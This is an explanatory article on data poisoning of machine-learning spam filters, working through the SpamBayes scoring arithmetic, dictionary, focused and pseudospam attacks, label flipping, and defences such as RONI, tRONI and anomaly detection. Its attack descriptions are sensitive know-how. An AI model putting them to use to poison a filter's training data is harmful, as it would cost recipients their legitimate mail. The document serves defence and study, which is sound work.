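# Rejecting Blatantly Bad Training Examples to Protect Spam Filters from Data Poisoning

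## How does a spam filter learn, and how can an attacker reach its training data?

Spam is unwanted email sent indiscriminately to people who have no relationship with the sender. Ham is the colloquial word for legitimate email. A spam filter is a program that tells the two apart, usually delivering ham to the inbox and moving spam to a folder that few people open. According to *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), nearly all filters at the time used hand-written rules, machine learning or both. A learning filter derives its own rules from past email, so anyone who can influence that email can influence the rules. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained filter makes the errors the attacker wants.

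### Learning from labelled mail

A training example is a message plus a label, either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). The filter describes each message by measurable traits, called features, such as whether a given word appears. During training, it learns how strongly each feature indicates spam.

SpamBayes, an open-source filter and the target of some well-known poisoning experiments, shows the arithmetic plainly. Its features are tokens, mostly words, from a message's body and header (the lines that record its sender and route). In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out how it scores a token *w*:

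$$P_S(w)=\frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w)+r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the token, and $r_H(w)$ is the share of ham messages that do. Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and "agenda" appears in 10 of the spam and 200 of the ham. Its score is about 0.05, a strong sign of ham. If an attacker then gets 100 more messages containing "agenda" into the training set with the label "spam", the score rises to about 0.33, even though the attacker has not changed the filter's code or any of the original mail.

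SpamBayes then blends the raw score with a prior guess $x$, so that a word seen only once or twice cannot count for much:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages containing the word, and $s$ sets the strength of the prior. A statistical test combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative tokens into one message score between 0 and 1. With its default thresholds, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

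Large mail services had moved to more complex filters by 2007. In that year's *Communications of the ACM*, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman described filters that adjust tens or hundreds of thousands of word weights to fit the training examples as closely as possible. Because these filters still learn by fitting labeled examples, bad labels still damage them.

A filter can lose ham (a false positive) or deliver spam (a false negative). Cormack considers lost ham usually worse, because an urgent message from a spouse could go missing unnoticed, though delivering a virus or a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving up passwords or similar information) can be worse still. Operators therefore set the threshold so that the filter blocks a message only when it is almost certainly spam. Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* tested six open-source filters on 49,086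 messages that one person received in 2003 and 2004, and found that filters reading message content could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. A user who suddenly loses ham at many times that rate has good reason to switch the filter off.

### Where the labels come from

Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it alone for many months. Spammers learned which words to avoid. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman later found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Operators therefore retrain periodically (Nelson and colleagues assume weekly), and every retraining needs fresh labels from somewhere. The usual label sources are:

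- **Report buttons:** users click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".
- **Polled users:** the operator asks chosen people to label a message they received, as Hotmail did with over 100,000 volunteers a day in 2007.
- **Trap addresses (honeypots):** these should receive no legitimate mail, so whatever arrives counts as spam.
- **Staff:** administrators or analysts read messages and label them by hand.
- **Fixed rules:** hand-written tests score a message, and by default SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, learns anything below 0.1 as ham and anything above 12 as spam.
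- **The filter's own verdicts:** the filter trains on each message under the label it has just assigned.

Not reporting a message can also label it as ham. *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's account of Google's filtering from about 2007, warns that many users seldom or never press the report button. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training examples could teach the filter that most of it is ham. To reduce this problem, Google used rules of thumb when sampling messages.

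### Poisoning, evasion and an early quarrel

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the current official terms in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Poisoning is interference with a model during training, and evasion is changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Older spam papers often use the terms from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), in which attacks that influence training are "causative" and those that do not are "exploratory".

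A spammer can evade a filter by disguising a message. One trick split the word "free" with an invisible HTML comment, so that readers saw the word but the filter could not detect it. The trick appeared in 7% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and 15% in 2004. Evasion leaves the filter unchanged, so each new message needs its own disguise. Poisoning changes the filter that checks every later message, which is why *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, stresses the long-lasting effects of poisoning.

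The same message can both evade a spam filter and poison it. Spam padded with innocent words may slip past the filter. If the recipient then reports it, the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

Vendors argued about such padding in the early 2000s under the name "Bayesian poisoning", after the statistics behind filters like SpamBayes. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that vendors' opinions tended to match the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, warned that the padding worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, reported little if any effect. Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filtering, argued that spammers cannot guess the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate, which are the names of friends and the jargon of a job. Graham-Cumming was not neutral either, since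 he wrote for POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

Much of the evidence he gathered concerns what is now called evasion. When he added random words to spam in 2004, only 0.04% of the messages got through. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that adding random or common words did not get spam past a simple Bayesian filter, but adding words more typical of ham than of spam did. Stern, Mason and Shepherd came closer to poisoning in 2004, when they added common English words to the spam they used for both training and testing. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

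Graham-Cumming also tried to poison a filter that trained on its own classifications. He sent it 341,700 spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter string, to dilute the scores of real spam words. Afterward, only 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages got through. He judged Bayesian poisoning to be "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages and filling them with a dictionary's worth of ordinary words, which suggested that poisoning was practical after all.

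### What an attacker wants

An attacker's obvious aim is to get spam delivered. Barreno and colleagues give a toy example in which a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a harmless-looking message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words are present cannot distinguish the two, so if it learns the harmless-looking message as ham, it may also deliver the pitch.

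An attacker may instead try to make the filter block ham in general. Once the filter has blocked enough real mail, the owner either turns it off or searches the spam folder for lost messages, and sees the spam in both cases. An attacker may also try to block only one sender's mail. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to stop a customer from reading competing bids for a contract, and this attacker wants the filter to stay on and seem to work.

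| Aim | Error | Term in Barreno and colleagues | Term in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let spam through | Delivered spam | Integrity attack | Integrity violation |
| Block ham in general | Lost ham across the inbox | Indiscriminate availability attack | Availability poisoning |
| Block one sender's mail | Lost ham from one source | Targeted availability attack | Targeted poisoning, an integrity violation |

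Barreno and colleagues and NIST classify an attack that blocks one sender's legitimate mail differently. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by the type of error they cause, so any loss of legitimate mail is an availability problem. NIST reserves "availability" for damage that makes the whole system unusable. Readers who move between the spam papers and the newer literature have to check which sense applies.

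### Two routes into the training data

One way an attacker can reach the training data is by sending mail. If the operator trains the filter on all incoming mail, any message the attacker sends becomes training data. If people label the training mail by hand, attack messages are still included, correctly labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues suggest that if the filter trains only on its mistakes, an attacker could design messages that the current filter misclassifies.

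An attacker's other option is to supply false labels, which NIST calls label flipping. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created thousands of webmail accounts by paying or tricking people into solving the puzzles meant to stop them. If a filter learns from account holders' clicks, spammers could use each of these accounts to cast false "not spam" votes. Cormack raised the same concern about filters that pool feedback from many users.

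The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on the goal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate markedly reduced a filter's accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues caution that making a model unusable through simple label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples. Both can be true because letting more spam through is easier than making the filter unusable. False labels are also easier to spot than "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker controls the example but not its label. *SAGE* notes that these attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

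Nelson and colleagues call their starting point the contamination assumption: "the adversary can control some of the user's training data". They add two limits. The attacker may write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, so the experiments used either an empty header or one copied whole from a random piece of spam. And every attack message enters training as spam, never as ham. The attacker needs little inside knowledge, in many cases only the language the victim writes in. (The NIST taxonomy describes the attack as requiring full knowledge of the model and its training data, which overstates it.)

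The rule about labels matters most. Attack mail labelled as spam can easily make innocent words look bad, but it is much less effective at making spam look good, as Graham-Cumming's 341,700 messages showed. Nelson and colleagues note that attackers who could get their mail labelled as ham might mount "more powerful attacks" that put spam in the inbox. Careful hand labelling can stop attackers from choosing the label, as Barreno and colleagues point out, but a report button open to every account holder may let them choose it.

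Theory gives a rough sense of how much contamination is too much. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li, who let an attacker control a fraction β of the training examples completely. In general, no learner can then guarantee an error rate of ε or better if

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target of 1% errors, the limit is just under 1% of the training data. This is a worst case, and some filters facing weaker attackers may do better. Still, it shows why even a small poisoned share (the attacker's fraction of the training data) deserves attention.

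### Two defences

Early rejection means refusing a training example, or a whole batch, before it can affect the filter in use. Researchers mostly call it data sanitization. Its premise, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, is that poisoned examples typically look different from examples that attackers do not control. A blatantly bad example differs so much, in its content, its label or its effect on the filter, that a simple test catches it. Nelson and colleagues proposed one such test, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which refuses a message if training on it makes a trial filter worse. (The NIST taxonomy expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", apparently by mistake.) The decision depends on the example, regardless of who supplied it. Early rejection has difficulty with marginal examples, which an honest person might label either way.

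The second defence limits who may label an example and how much any one source's label counts. It follows a security principle called separation of privilege, which requires two or more independent approvals for a sensitive action. SpamAssassin applies a small version of this principle to evidence by requiring at least three points from the header and three from the body before it automatically learns a message as spam. Hotmail instead restricted who could label messages. According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, nobody could volunteer for its labelling panel. Microsoft sent invitations at random to holders of qualifying accounts at least six months old, so a spammer who registered a thousand new accounts would have had to wait half a year for a chance of being invited.

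## What can blatantly bad examples do to a filter that trains on everything?

Retraining helps an attacker who wants a statistical filter to lose ham, because that is when the filter learns from the attack mail. By 2006, retraining had seemed to be the solution to attacks on these filters, but the attacks tested were attempts to get spam delivered. Graham-Cumming called regular retraining vital, citing Lowd and Meek's finding that it stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained attack messages.

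Many people who ran their own filters trained them on everything they received. According to *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), they accepted most of the filter's verdicts as labels and corrected the mistakes and the "unsure" messages by hand. Correcting labels does not keep attack mail out of the training data, because "spam" is the right label for it. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) doubted that anyone but the most sophisticated users could tell which spam would damage a filter trained on it.

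### From word scores to a verdict

SpamBayes records only whether a word appears in a message, so repeating a word in one email has no extra effect. It also ignores how much of the user's mail is spam. Robinson explained this choice in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003), arguing that a message should be judged by its own contents, regardless of how much spam its recipient gets.

With the default smoothing settings ($s=1$, $x=0.5$), a word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham scores 0.75 instead of 1. After ten spam messages it scores 0.95, and after a hundred more than 0.99. Smoothing therefore limits the effect of words that appear in a few spam messages by chance, but it hardly protects the filter from someone who sends the same word in a hundred messages.

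To judge a new message, SpamBayes discards words scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps up to 150 of the rest, choosing those farthest from 0.5. It combines the $n$ remaining scores using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of several statistical tests:

$$S=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big)\qquad H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big)$$

$$I=\frac{1+S-H}{2}$$

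Here $f(w)$ is a word's smoothed score, and $\chi^2_{2n}(\cdot)$ is the probability that a chi-squared variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. $S$ is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and $H$ is close to 1 when they look like ham. (Nelson and colleagues swap the two letters in their 2008 paper, which leaves $I$ unchanged.) SpamBayes compares the message score $I$ with its thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9.

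The method needs two separate totals because some messages contain strong evidence of both spam and legitimate mail. Robinson's example is a message in which a friend forwards a piece of spam to talk about it. $S$ and $H$ are then about equal, so $I$ is near 0.5 and SpamBayes marks the message "unsure".

### Why rare words carry the damage

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. A rare word, perhaps a colleague's surname, appears in 20 of the ham and 2 of the spam. Before smoothing it scores 0.09, a good sign of ham. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them all as spam:

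$$P_S=\frac{103/5101}{103/5101+20/5000}\approx 0.83$$

A common word that appears in 500 ham and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23, so the word still counts as evidence of ham. Smoothing changes little here, since the rare word ends at 0.83 with or without it.

If five such rare words are the only informative words in an email, its score rises from 0.007 to 0.97, and SpamBayes classifies it as spam. If the email also contains five of the common words, its score rises from almost zero to about 0.62, which SpamBayes labels "unsure".

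Rare words are also the ones a personal filter relies on, including the names and jargon that Paul Graham thought spammers could not guess. An attacker who can include an entire vocabulary does not need to guess them accurately. Nelson points out that the rarer a word is, the faster its score moves, but the less likely it is to appear in a future message. The attacker makes up for this by including many words.

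SpamBayes users had already run into a harmless version of the problem. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* warns people to collect their ham and spam from the same sources. Several users had trained on current spam and old ham, and the filter quickly learned that any message dated 2001 was ham. The project also reports remarkably good results from very few training messages, which means that a similarly small number of bad messages can mislead the filter.

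### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues began by asking what a single attack message should contain if the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail. They made two observations:

- Adding one word to the attack does not change the score of any other word.
- Raising a word's score does not lower the score of a message that contains it.

It follows that the best attack message contains every possible word. Nobody can send that, so an attacker instead sends a long list of words the victim's correspondents are likely to use, which is why this is called a "dictionary attack".

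Nelson's 2010 thesis qualifies the second observation. SpamBayes ignores words with middling scores, so a mildly ham-like word whose score rises to 0.5 drops out of the calculation, and its absence can make a strongly ham-like message look slightly more like ham. Because SpamBayes doesn't account for the overall proportion of spam, including a word in the attack can also leave its score lower than omitting it would, but only if the training set holds at least seven times as much spam as ham. None of Nelson's experiments met that condition. The dictionary attack is therefore slightly less than optimal, but the results suggest that this makes little difference.

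The researchers used a public collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It is built on emails from the energy company Enron that became public as trial evidence. They drew sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested each poisoned filter on messages it had not trained on. They tried two word lists: the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

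With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the poisoned training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. Nelson later reran the experiment and got 37% for the Usenet version, 18% for the Aspell list, and 96% for a simulated attack containing every possible word. These rates appear to include ham marked "unsure" as well as ham marked "spam". The researchers considered "unsure" nearly as bad because the user has to go looking for the message in both cases.

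The attacker's choice of words matters more than their number. The Usenet list did twice as well as the dictionary despite being shorter. It includes slang and misspellings, and about 26,600 of its words occur in the test mail, compared with 16,100 from the dictionary. Even the top 25,000 Usenet words made the filter misclassify 19% of ham, slightly more than a dictionary four times as long.

Nelson also ran a test with smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, which shows how the filter classified the ham. At 1% contamination, the attacker contributed only about ten messages.

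| Attack word list | Ham marked ham | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked spam | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filters caught more spam than the clean one, so an operator who watched only how much spam reached the inbox would have thought the filter was improving.

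All these figures come from one filter. Nelson expected BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and the learning part of SpamAssassin to be vulnerable too, because they used the same underlying method. He expected SpamAssassin as a whole to suffer less, perhaps not at all, because training does not change its hand-written rules.

### A conspicuous attack

Poisoning 1% of the messages adds far more than 1% of the words, because the attack messages are so long. With 204 attack messages (2% of the total), the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original 10,000 messages combined, and the Aspell version contained 7 times as many. Each Usenet attack message had 90,000 tokens, so the original messages must have averaged fewer than 300.

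A dictionary message is a blatantly bad example because it is unusually long. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens, so a simple length limit would stop the attack in its basic form. Real ham may be longer, because the collection's creators removed many attachments. An attacker could also split the dictionary across more, shorter messages.

In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason (2008) proposed a related fix, limiting how many tokens the filter learns from any one message. Mason had co-authored the 2004 experiment that added common English words to training spam, and he thought the new attack was very similar. He wrote that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years between the two papers.

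Nelson thought some spammers had tried to poison filters. His thesis reproduces four messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, each a string of unrelated words that advertised nothing. One begins "brocade crown bethought chimney". He called such messages "strong evidence" of possible attacks on his colleagues' filter, though he had seen nothing on the scale needed to poison Gmail, Hotmail or Yahoo. The messages could also be failed attempts to get spam past the filter, so the senders' purpose remains uncertain.

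### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows something about a particular email doesn't need the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. For example, a company that wants to hide a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. If bids follow a standard template, the attacker can copy that too. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, the real bid looks like spam.

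In the 2008 experiment, the researchers chose 20 ham messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on a 5,000-message inbox, half of it spam. They then added 300 attack messages for each target. (The paper describes these as 16% of the training messages, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

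An attacker who guesses only some of the words in a target email can still succeed, because the attack raises the spam scores of the guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the missed ones. The missed words' scores fall only slightly as the total number of spam messages grows. In the worked example above, the score of a rare word absent from the attack would fall from 0.091 to 0.089, which does little to offset another word in the same email whose score has risen to 0.83.

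The attack looked stronger when Nelson repeated it. In 2008, with the attacker guessing half the words, 100 attack messages in the 5,000-message inbox misdirected the target 32% of the time. In the thesis, 101 attack messages in a 10,000-message inbox did so more than 90% of the time. This time, Nelson let the attacker know exactly half of each target's words, where before the proportion had varied by chance, and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. He considered the new results more accurate, but they offer little evidence about very short emails.

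With training sets of about 1,000 messages and roughly ten attack messages, the attack succeeded much more often when the attacker knew more of the target's words. Knowing 10% of the words kept 22% of targets from being marked as ham. That share rose to 70% when the attacker knew 30% of the words, and to 94% at 50%. When the attacker knew 90%, no targets were marked as ham, and 79% were marked as spam.

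Focused attack messages are much less conspicuous than dictionary messages. They are about as long as ordinary mail, and they affect how the filter classifies an email that has not yet arrived. For these reasons RONI, a test that easily catches dictionary messages, misses most focused attack messages. The victim also has little reason to suspect an attack, because the rest of the inbox looks normal.

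### When spam enters training as ham

In both of these attacks, the filter learns the attacker's mail under its correct label. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the inbox. Nelson's thesis describes a version of it that uses messages he calls "pseudospam". The attacker takes the header that a future spam campaign will use and attaches harmless text, such as a newspaper article or a passage from a book. If the filter learns these messages as ham, it starts treating features of the header as signs of ham. The attacker then sends the real spam under the same header.

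Pseudospam works by the same arithmetic as the dictionary attack, but it lowers token scores instead of raising them. Suppose a header token appears in 50 of 5,000 spam messages and in no ham. Its score before smoothing is 1. After the filter learns 101 pseudospam messages containing it as ham, the score falls to 0.34, and the token now counts as evidence that a message is ham.

Nelson tested this on 10,000-message inboxes. With "unsure" verdicts counted as errors, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of the target spam before the attack and more than 80% when pseudospam made up 1% of the training set. (The thesis gives that 1% as "a few hundred" messages, but 1% of 10,000 is about 100.) The filter still caught spam from other senders because it had different headers, and it classified ordinary ham no less accurately than before.

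The attack's power comes mostly from how its messages are labeled. When Nelson trained the filter on the same messages labeled as spam, its error rate on ordinary spam rose to only about 15%, even with many attack messages.

The attacker needs the victim's help, so Nelson found this scenario less compelling than the other two. Some people would mark an unsolicited newspaper article as spam. Others might not think it offensive enough to bother, or might not check at all. SpamBayes made it easy not to check, because its web training page ticked "ham" or "spam" beside each message according to the filter's own guess and left the user to "correct the odd mistake" (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2009). A pseudospam message that the filter classified as ham would therefore enter training as ham unless the user changed the tick.

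## How can a bad example be recognised before training?

A length limit would stop the dictionary attack only until the attacker split the word list across shorter messages. More general tests check for any kind of damage or strangeness. An operator can train a trial filter on a message and see whether the filter gets worse, compare the message and its label with other mail, or measure how a whole batch of new messages affects the filter before releasing the updated version. These tests work best when the operator has some mail that no attacker could have influenced.

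### Testing what a message does

In their 2008 test of RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), Nelson and colleagues checked each candidate message $Q$ as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages ($T$) and 50 validation messages ($V$) at random from the existing training mail, half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on $T$ and another on $T$ plus $Q$.
3. Classify $V$ with both filters and compare their mistakes.
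4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the results.
5. Refuse $Q$ if the average damage exceeds a threshold.

A dictionary message makes the filter lose ham, so the damage to look for is the drop in correctly classified ham:

$$\Delta(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[h_i(T_i)-h_i(T_i\cup\{Q\})\Big]$$

Here $h_i(\cdot)$ is the number of ham messages in $V_i$ that a filter marks as ham after training on the set in brackets.

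The trial filters have to be trained on few messages, or adding a single message would make no visible difference. Suppose a word appears in one of the ten ham messages in $T$ and in none of the spam. SpamBayes gives it a smoothed score of 0.25, which counts as evidence of ham. After one dictionary message labelled spam is added, the score rises to 0.48, and SpamBayes ignores the word. A word that is not in $T$ goes from a neutral 0.5 to 0.75 and becomes evidence of spam. In a filter trained on 10,000 messages, a word found in 500 of the 5,000 ham messages and in no spam would have its score rise only from 0.001 to 0.003 after the same addition.

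The researchers tested RONI on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on any dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the trial filters classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures rejects all the attack messages and none of the ordinary ones.

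The gap between ordinary spam and dictionary messages is narrower than RONI's perfect score suggests. In validation sets with about 25 ham messages each, training on the worst ordinary spam message lowered the share of ham classified correctly by about 18 percentage points, compared with at least 27 for a dictionary message. One added message can easily change how a filter trained on only 20 behaves. The test also included only 120 ordinary spam messages, so even if RONI wrongly rejected 2.5% of ordinary spam, it would have had about a 5% chance of making no errors. The researchers called the experiments preliminary.

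On the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Another subscriber, Amedee Van Gasse, replied that he probably did something like it already, "just intuitively", when training a filter by hand.

Members of the same group ran a larger test in 2010, training each trial filter on 100 messages and testing it on another 100. They also found a way to set RONI's threshold in advance, by measuring how 50 ordinary messages from the existing training mail, half ham and half spam, affect accuracy. RONI then rejects any candidate that lowers accuracy on either ham or spam if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median for those 50.

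RONI again caught every dictionary message, this time by a wide margin, with damage more than five standard deviations from the median. When Usenet dictionary messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000, the filter correctly classified 47% of ham without RONI and 95% with it. RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail.

The larger test took about a hundred times as long as ordinary training, though the researchers had not optimised the code. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out that the number of trial filters grows in proportion to the number of messages. With three pairs of training and quiz sets per candidate, as in the 2010 test, an operator checking 10,000 new messages would have to train 30,000 extra filters. Training each one takes little computation in SpamBayes, which only counts words, but would take much more in a filter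 that learns by repeatedly adjusting thousands of weights.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises RONI because it needs many trial runs to give a little information about each example, and because its designers did not specify how to draw the trial sets. That choice affects both how many bad examples the test catches and how many good ones it rejects.

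### What the quiz mail leaves out

RONI can only detect damage to the kinds of mail in its validation set, so it misses most focused attack messages. In 2008 it could not distinguish them from ordinary spam.

In the 2010 test, RONI caught 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The extra words gave the attack more in common with the quiz mail. But removing a quarter of the attack messages did little for the victim. When the attacker knew every word, the filter marked only 21% of the targets as ham with RONI and none without it.

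Suciu and colleagues designed a version for such cases, called target-aware RONI or tRONI. It asks whether a training example changes the verdict on one particular message:

1. Draw several small training sets whose filters classify the target correctly.
2. Add the candidate to each set and retrain.
3. Refuse the candidate if the share of filters that now misjudge the target exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat with lower thresholds, to remove the most harmful examples first and subtler ones later.

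To use tRONI, the operator must already know which message the filter got wrong and what the right answer was. A company that finds a supplier's bid in its spam folder could use tRONI to identify the training messages responsible and remove them before the next retraining, but it may have found the bid too late. RONI and tRONI also test examples one at a time, so they may miss examples that do harm only in combination.

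The quiz can also be a poor match for honest contributors' data. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports a test of RONI in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The validation data contained an even mix of every category, while each device held its own kind of data. RONI could not reliably stop attackers who controlled several of the devices. Similarly, a quiz of English office email is a poor measure of how training on a message will affect a Portuguese speaker's inbox.

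RONI has performed worse outside classification. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which studies poisoning attacks on models that predict a number, found that RONI was not consistently effective. In one comparison, mean squared error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence. The attacks were designed to do as much harm as possible to a different kind of model, so that figure does not apply to spam filters, but it shows that removing examples based on their measured effect can make a model worse than keeping them all.

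Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the bad messages and correcting for them afterwards. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so new thresholds might still separate the two. They trained SpamBayes on half of the mail, scored the other half, and chose thresholds from those scores. The filter no longer marked any ham as spam, but with only 1% contamination it marked almost all spam as "unsure", because new thresholds could not restore the information that the attack had destroyed.

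### Measuring how strange a message looks

Anomaly tests avoid retraining a filter for every message. They treat a message as a list of numbers $x$, one for each feature, and calculate how far it departs from the rest of the mail. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, define five such tests, which cover most of the common approaches:

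| Test | Score of message $x$ with label $y$ | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$ | The message is far from the average message with its label |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_{\text{ham}}-\mu_{\text{spam}})^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | The message is far from that average along the line between average ham and average spam |
| Loss | $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x)$ | A filter trained on all the data disagrees with the label, or barely agrees |
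| Subspace | $\lVert(I-\beta\beta^\top)x\rVert_2$ | The message combines features in a way that most mail does not |
| Nearest-neighbour | $\lVert x-x_{(5)}\rVert_2$ | The message has few others close to it |

In these formulas, $\mu_y$ is the average of all messages with label $y$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights the filter has learned. The loss formula is the one used by support vector machines, a common type of classifier, with $y=+1$ for ham and $y=-1$ for spam. The columns of $\beta$ are the main directions in which messages vary, found by singular value decomposition. Koh and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variation. The message $x_{(5)}$ is the fifth closest to $x$.

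A small example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a filter counts only the words "meeting", "pills" and "cricket". The average ham message is $(2,0,0)$ and the average spam message is $(0,2,0)$. Two new messages are labelled "ham". One is a genuine email from a cricket club, $(2,0,10)$, and the other is a typical spam message with a false label, $(0,2,0)$. For the loss test, let the filter's weights be $(0.5,-0.5,0)$. For the subspace test, let the main directions be "meeting" and "pills".

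| Test | Genuine cricket email | Spam falsely labelled ham |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 | 2.8 |
| Slab | 0 | 8 |
| Loss | 0 | 2 |
| Subspace | 10 | 0 |

The cricket email is much more unusual than the falsely labelled spam under the distance and subspace tests. The slab and loss tests reverse this order because they ignore words that do not help to separate ham from spam. The nearest-neighbour result depends on the rest of the mail, so the cricket email looks normal if the collection contains five similar messages from the club. The false label does not affect the subspace or nearest-neighbour score, since neither formula contains $y$.

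An operator worried about both dictionary messages and false "not spam" reports needs more than one test, because a dictionary message has strange content, like the cricket email, while a false report is ordinary spam with the wrong label. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* argues that outlier tests in general can pick out harmless oddities, as the cricket club's case illustrates, because they do not measure whether an example affects any prediction that matters.

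### Setting the threshold

Every anomaly test needs a threshold for what counts as strange. Koh and colleagues assume a defender who discards a fixed share of each class, such as the strangest 5% of ham and the strangest 5% of spam. This rule is easy to apply, but it discards 5% of the mail even when nobody attacks. It also cannot remove all the poison if the attacker supplies more than 5% of the mail.

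Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, use trusted mail to set the rejection threshold instead. They split the trusted messages into ham and spam, fit a separate detector to each group, and score the messages. If they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores, they expect to reject about 1% of non-attack messages, with no limit on how many attack messages they can reject.

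Suppose 1,000 honest messages and 200 very strange attack messages arrive in one week, all with the same label. Discarding the strangest 5% removes 60 messages and leaves at least 140 of the attacker's. Discarding every message stranger than 99% of trusted mail would remove all 200, along with about ten honest messages.

The researchers tested their detectors on Spambase, a public collection of emails described by word frequencies. Removing duplicates left 2,443 ham and 1,657 spam messages, and the researchers recorded only whether each of 54 words was present. In each of ten trials, they trained a filter on 200 messages and fitted the detectors to 200 trusted ones. The attacker knew the filter and its training data and chose messages to do the most damage, but did not try to avoid detection.

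| Defence (99th percentile) | Error with no attack | Error with 40 attack messages added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted message | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted messages | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Local density | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The attack had almost no effect once a detector was in place. Comparing each message with only 20 trusted messages worked nearly as well as comparing it with all the trusted messages, which helps an operator who has millions to check.

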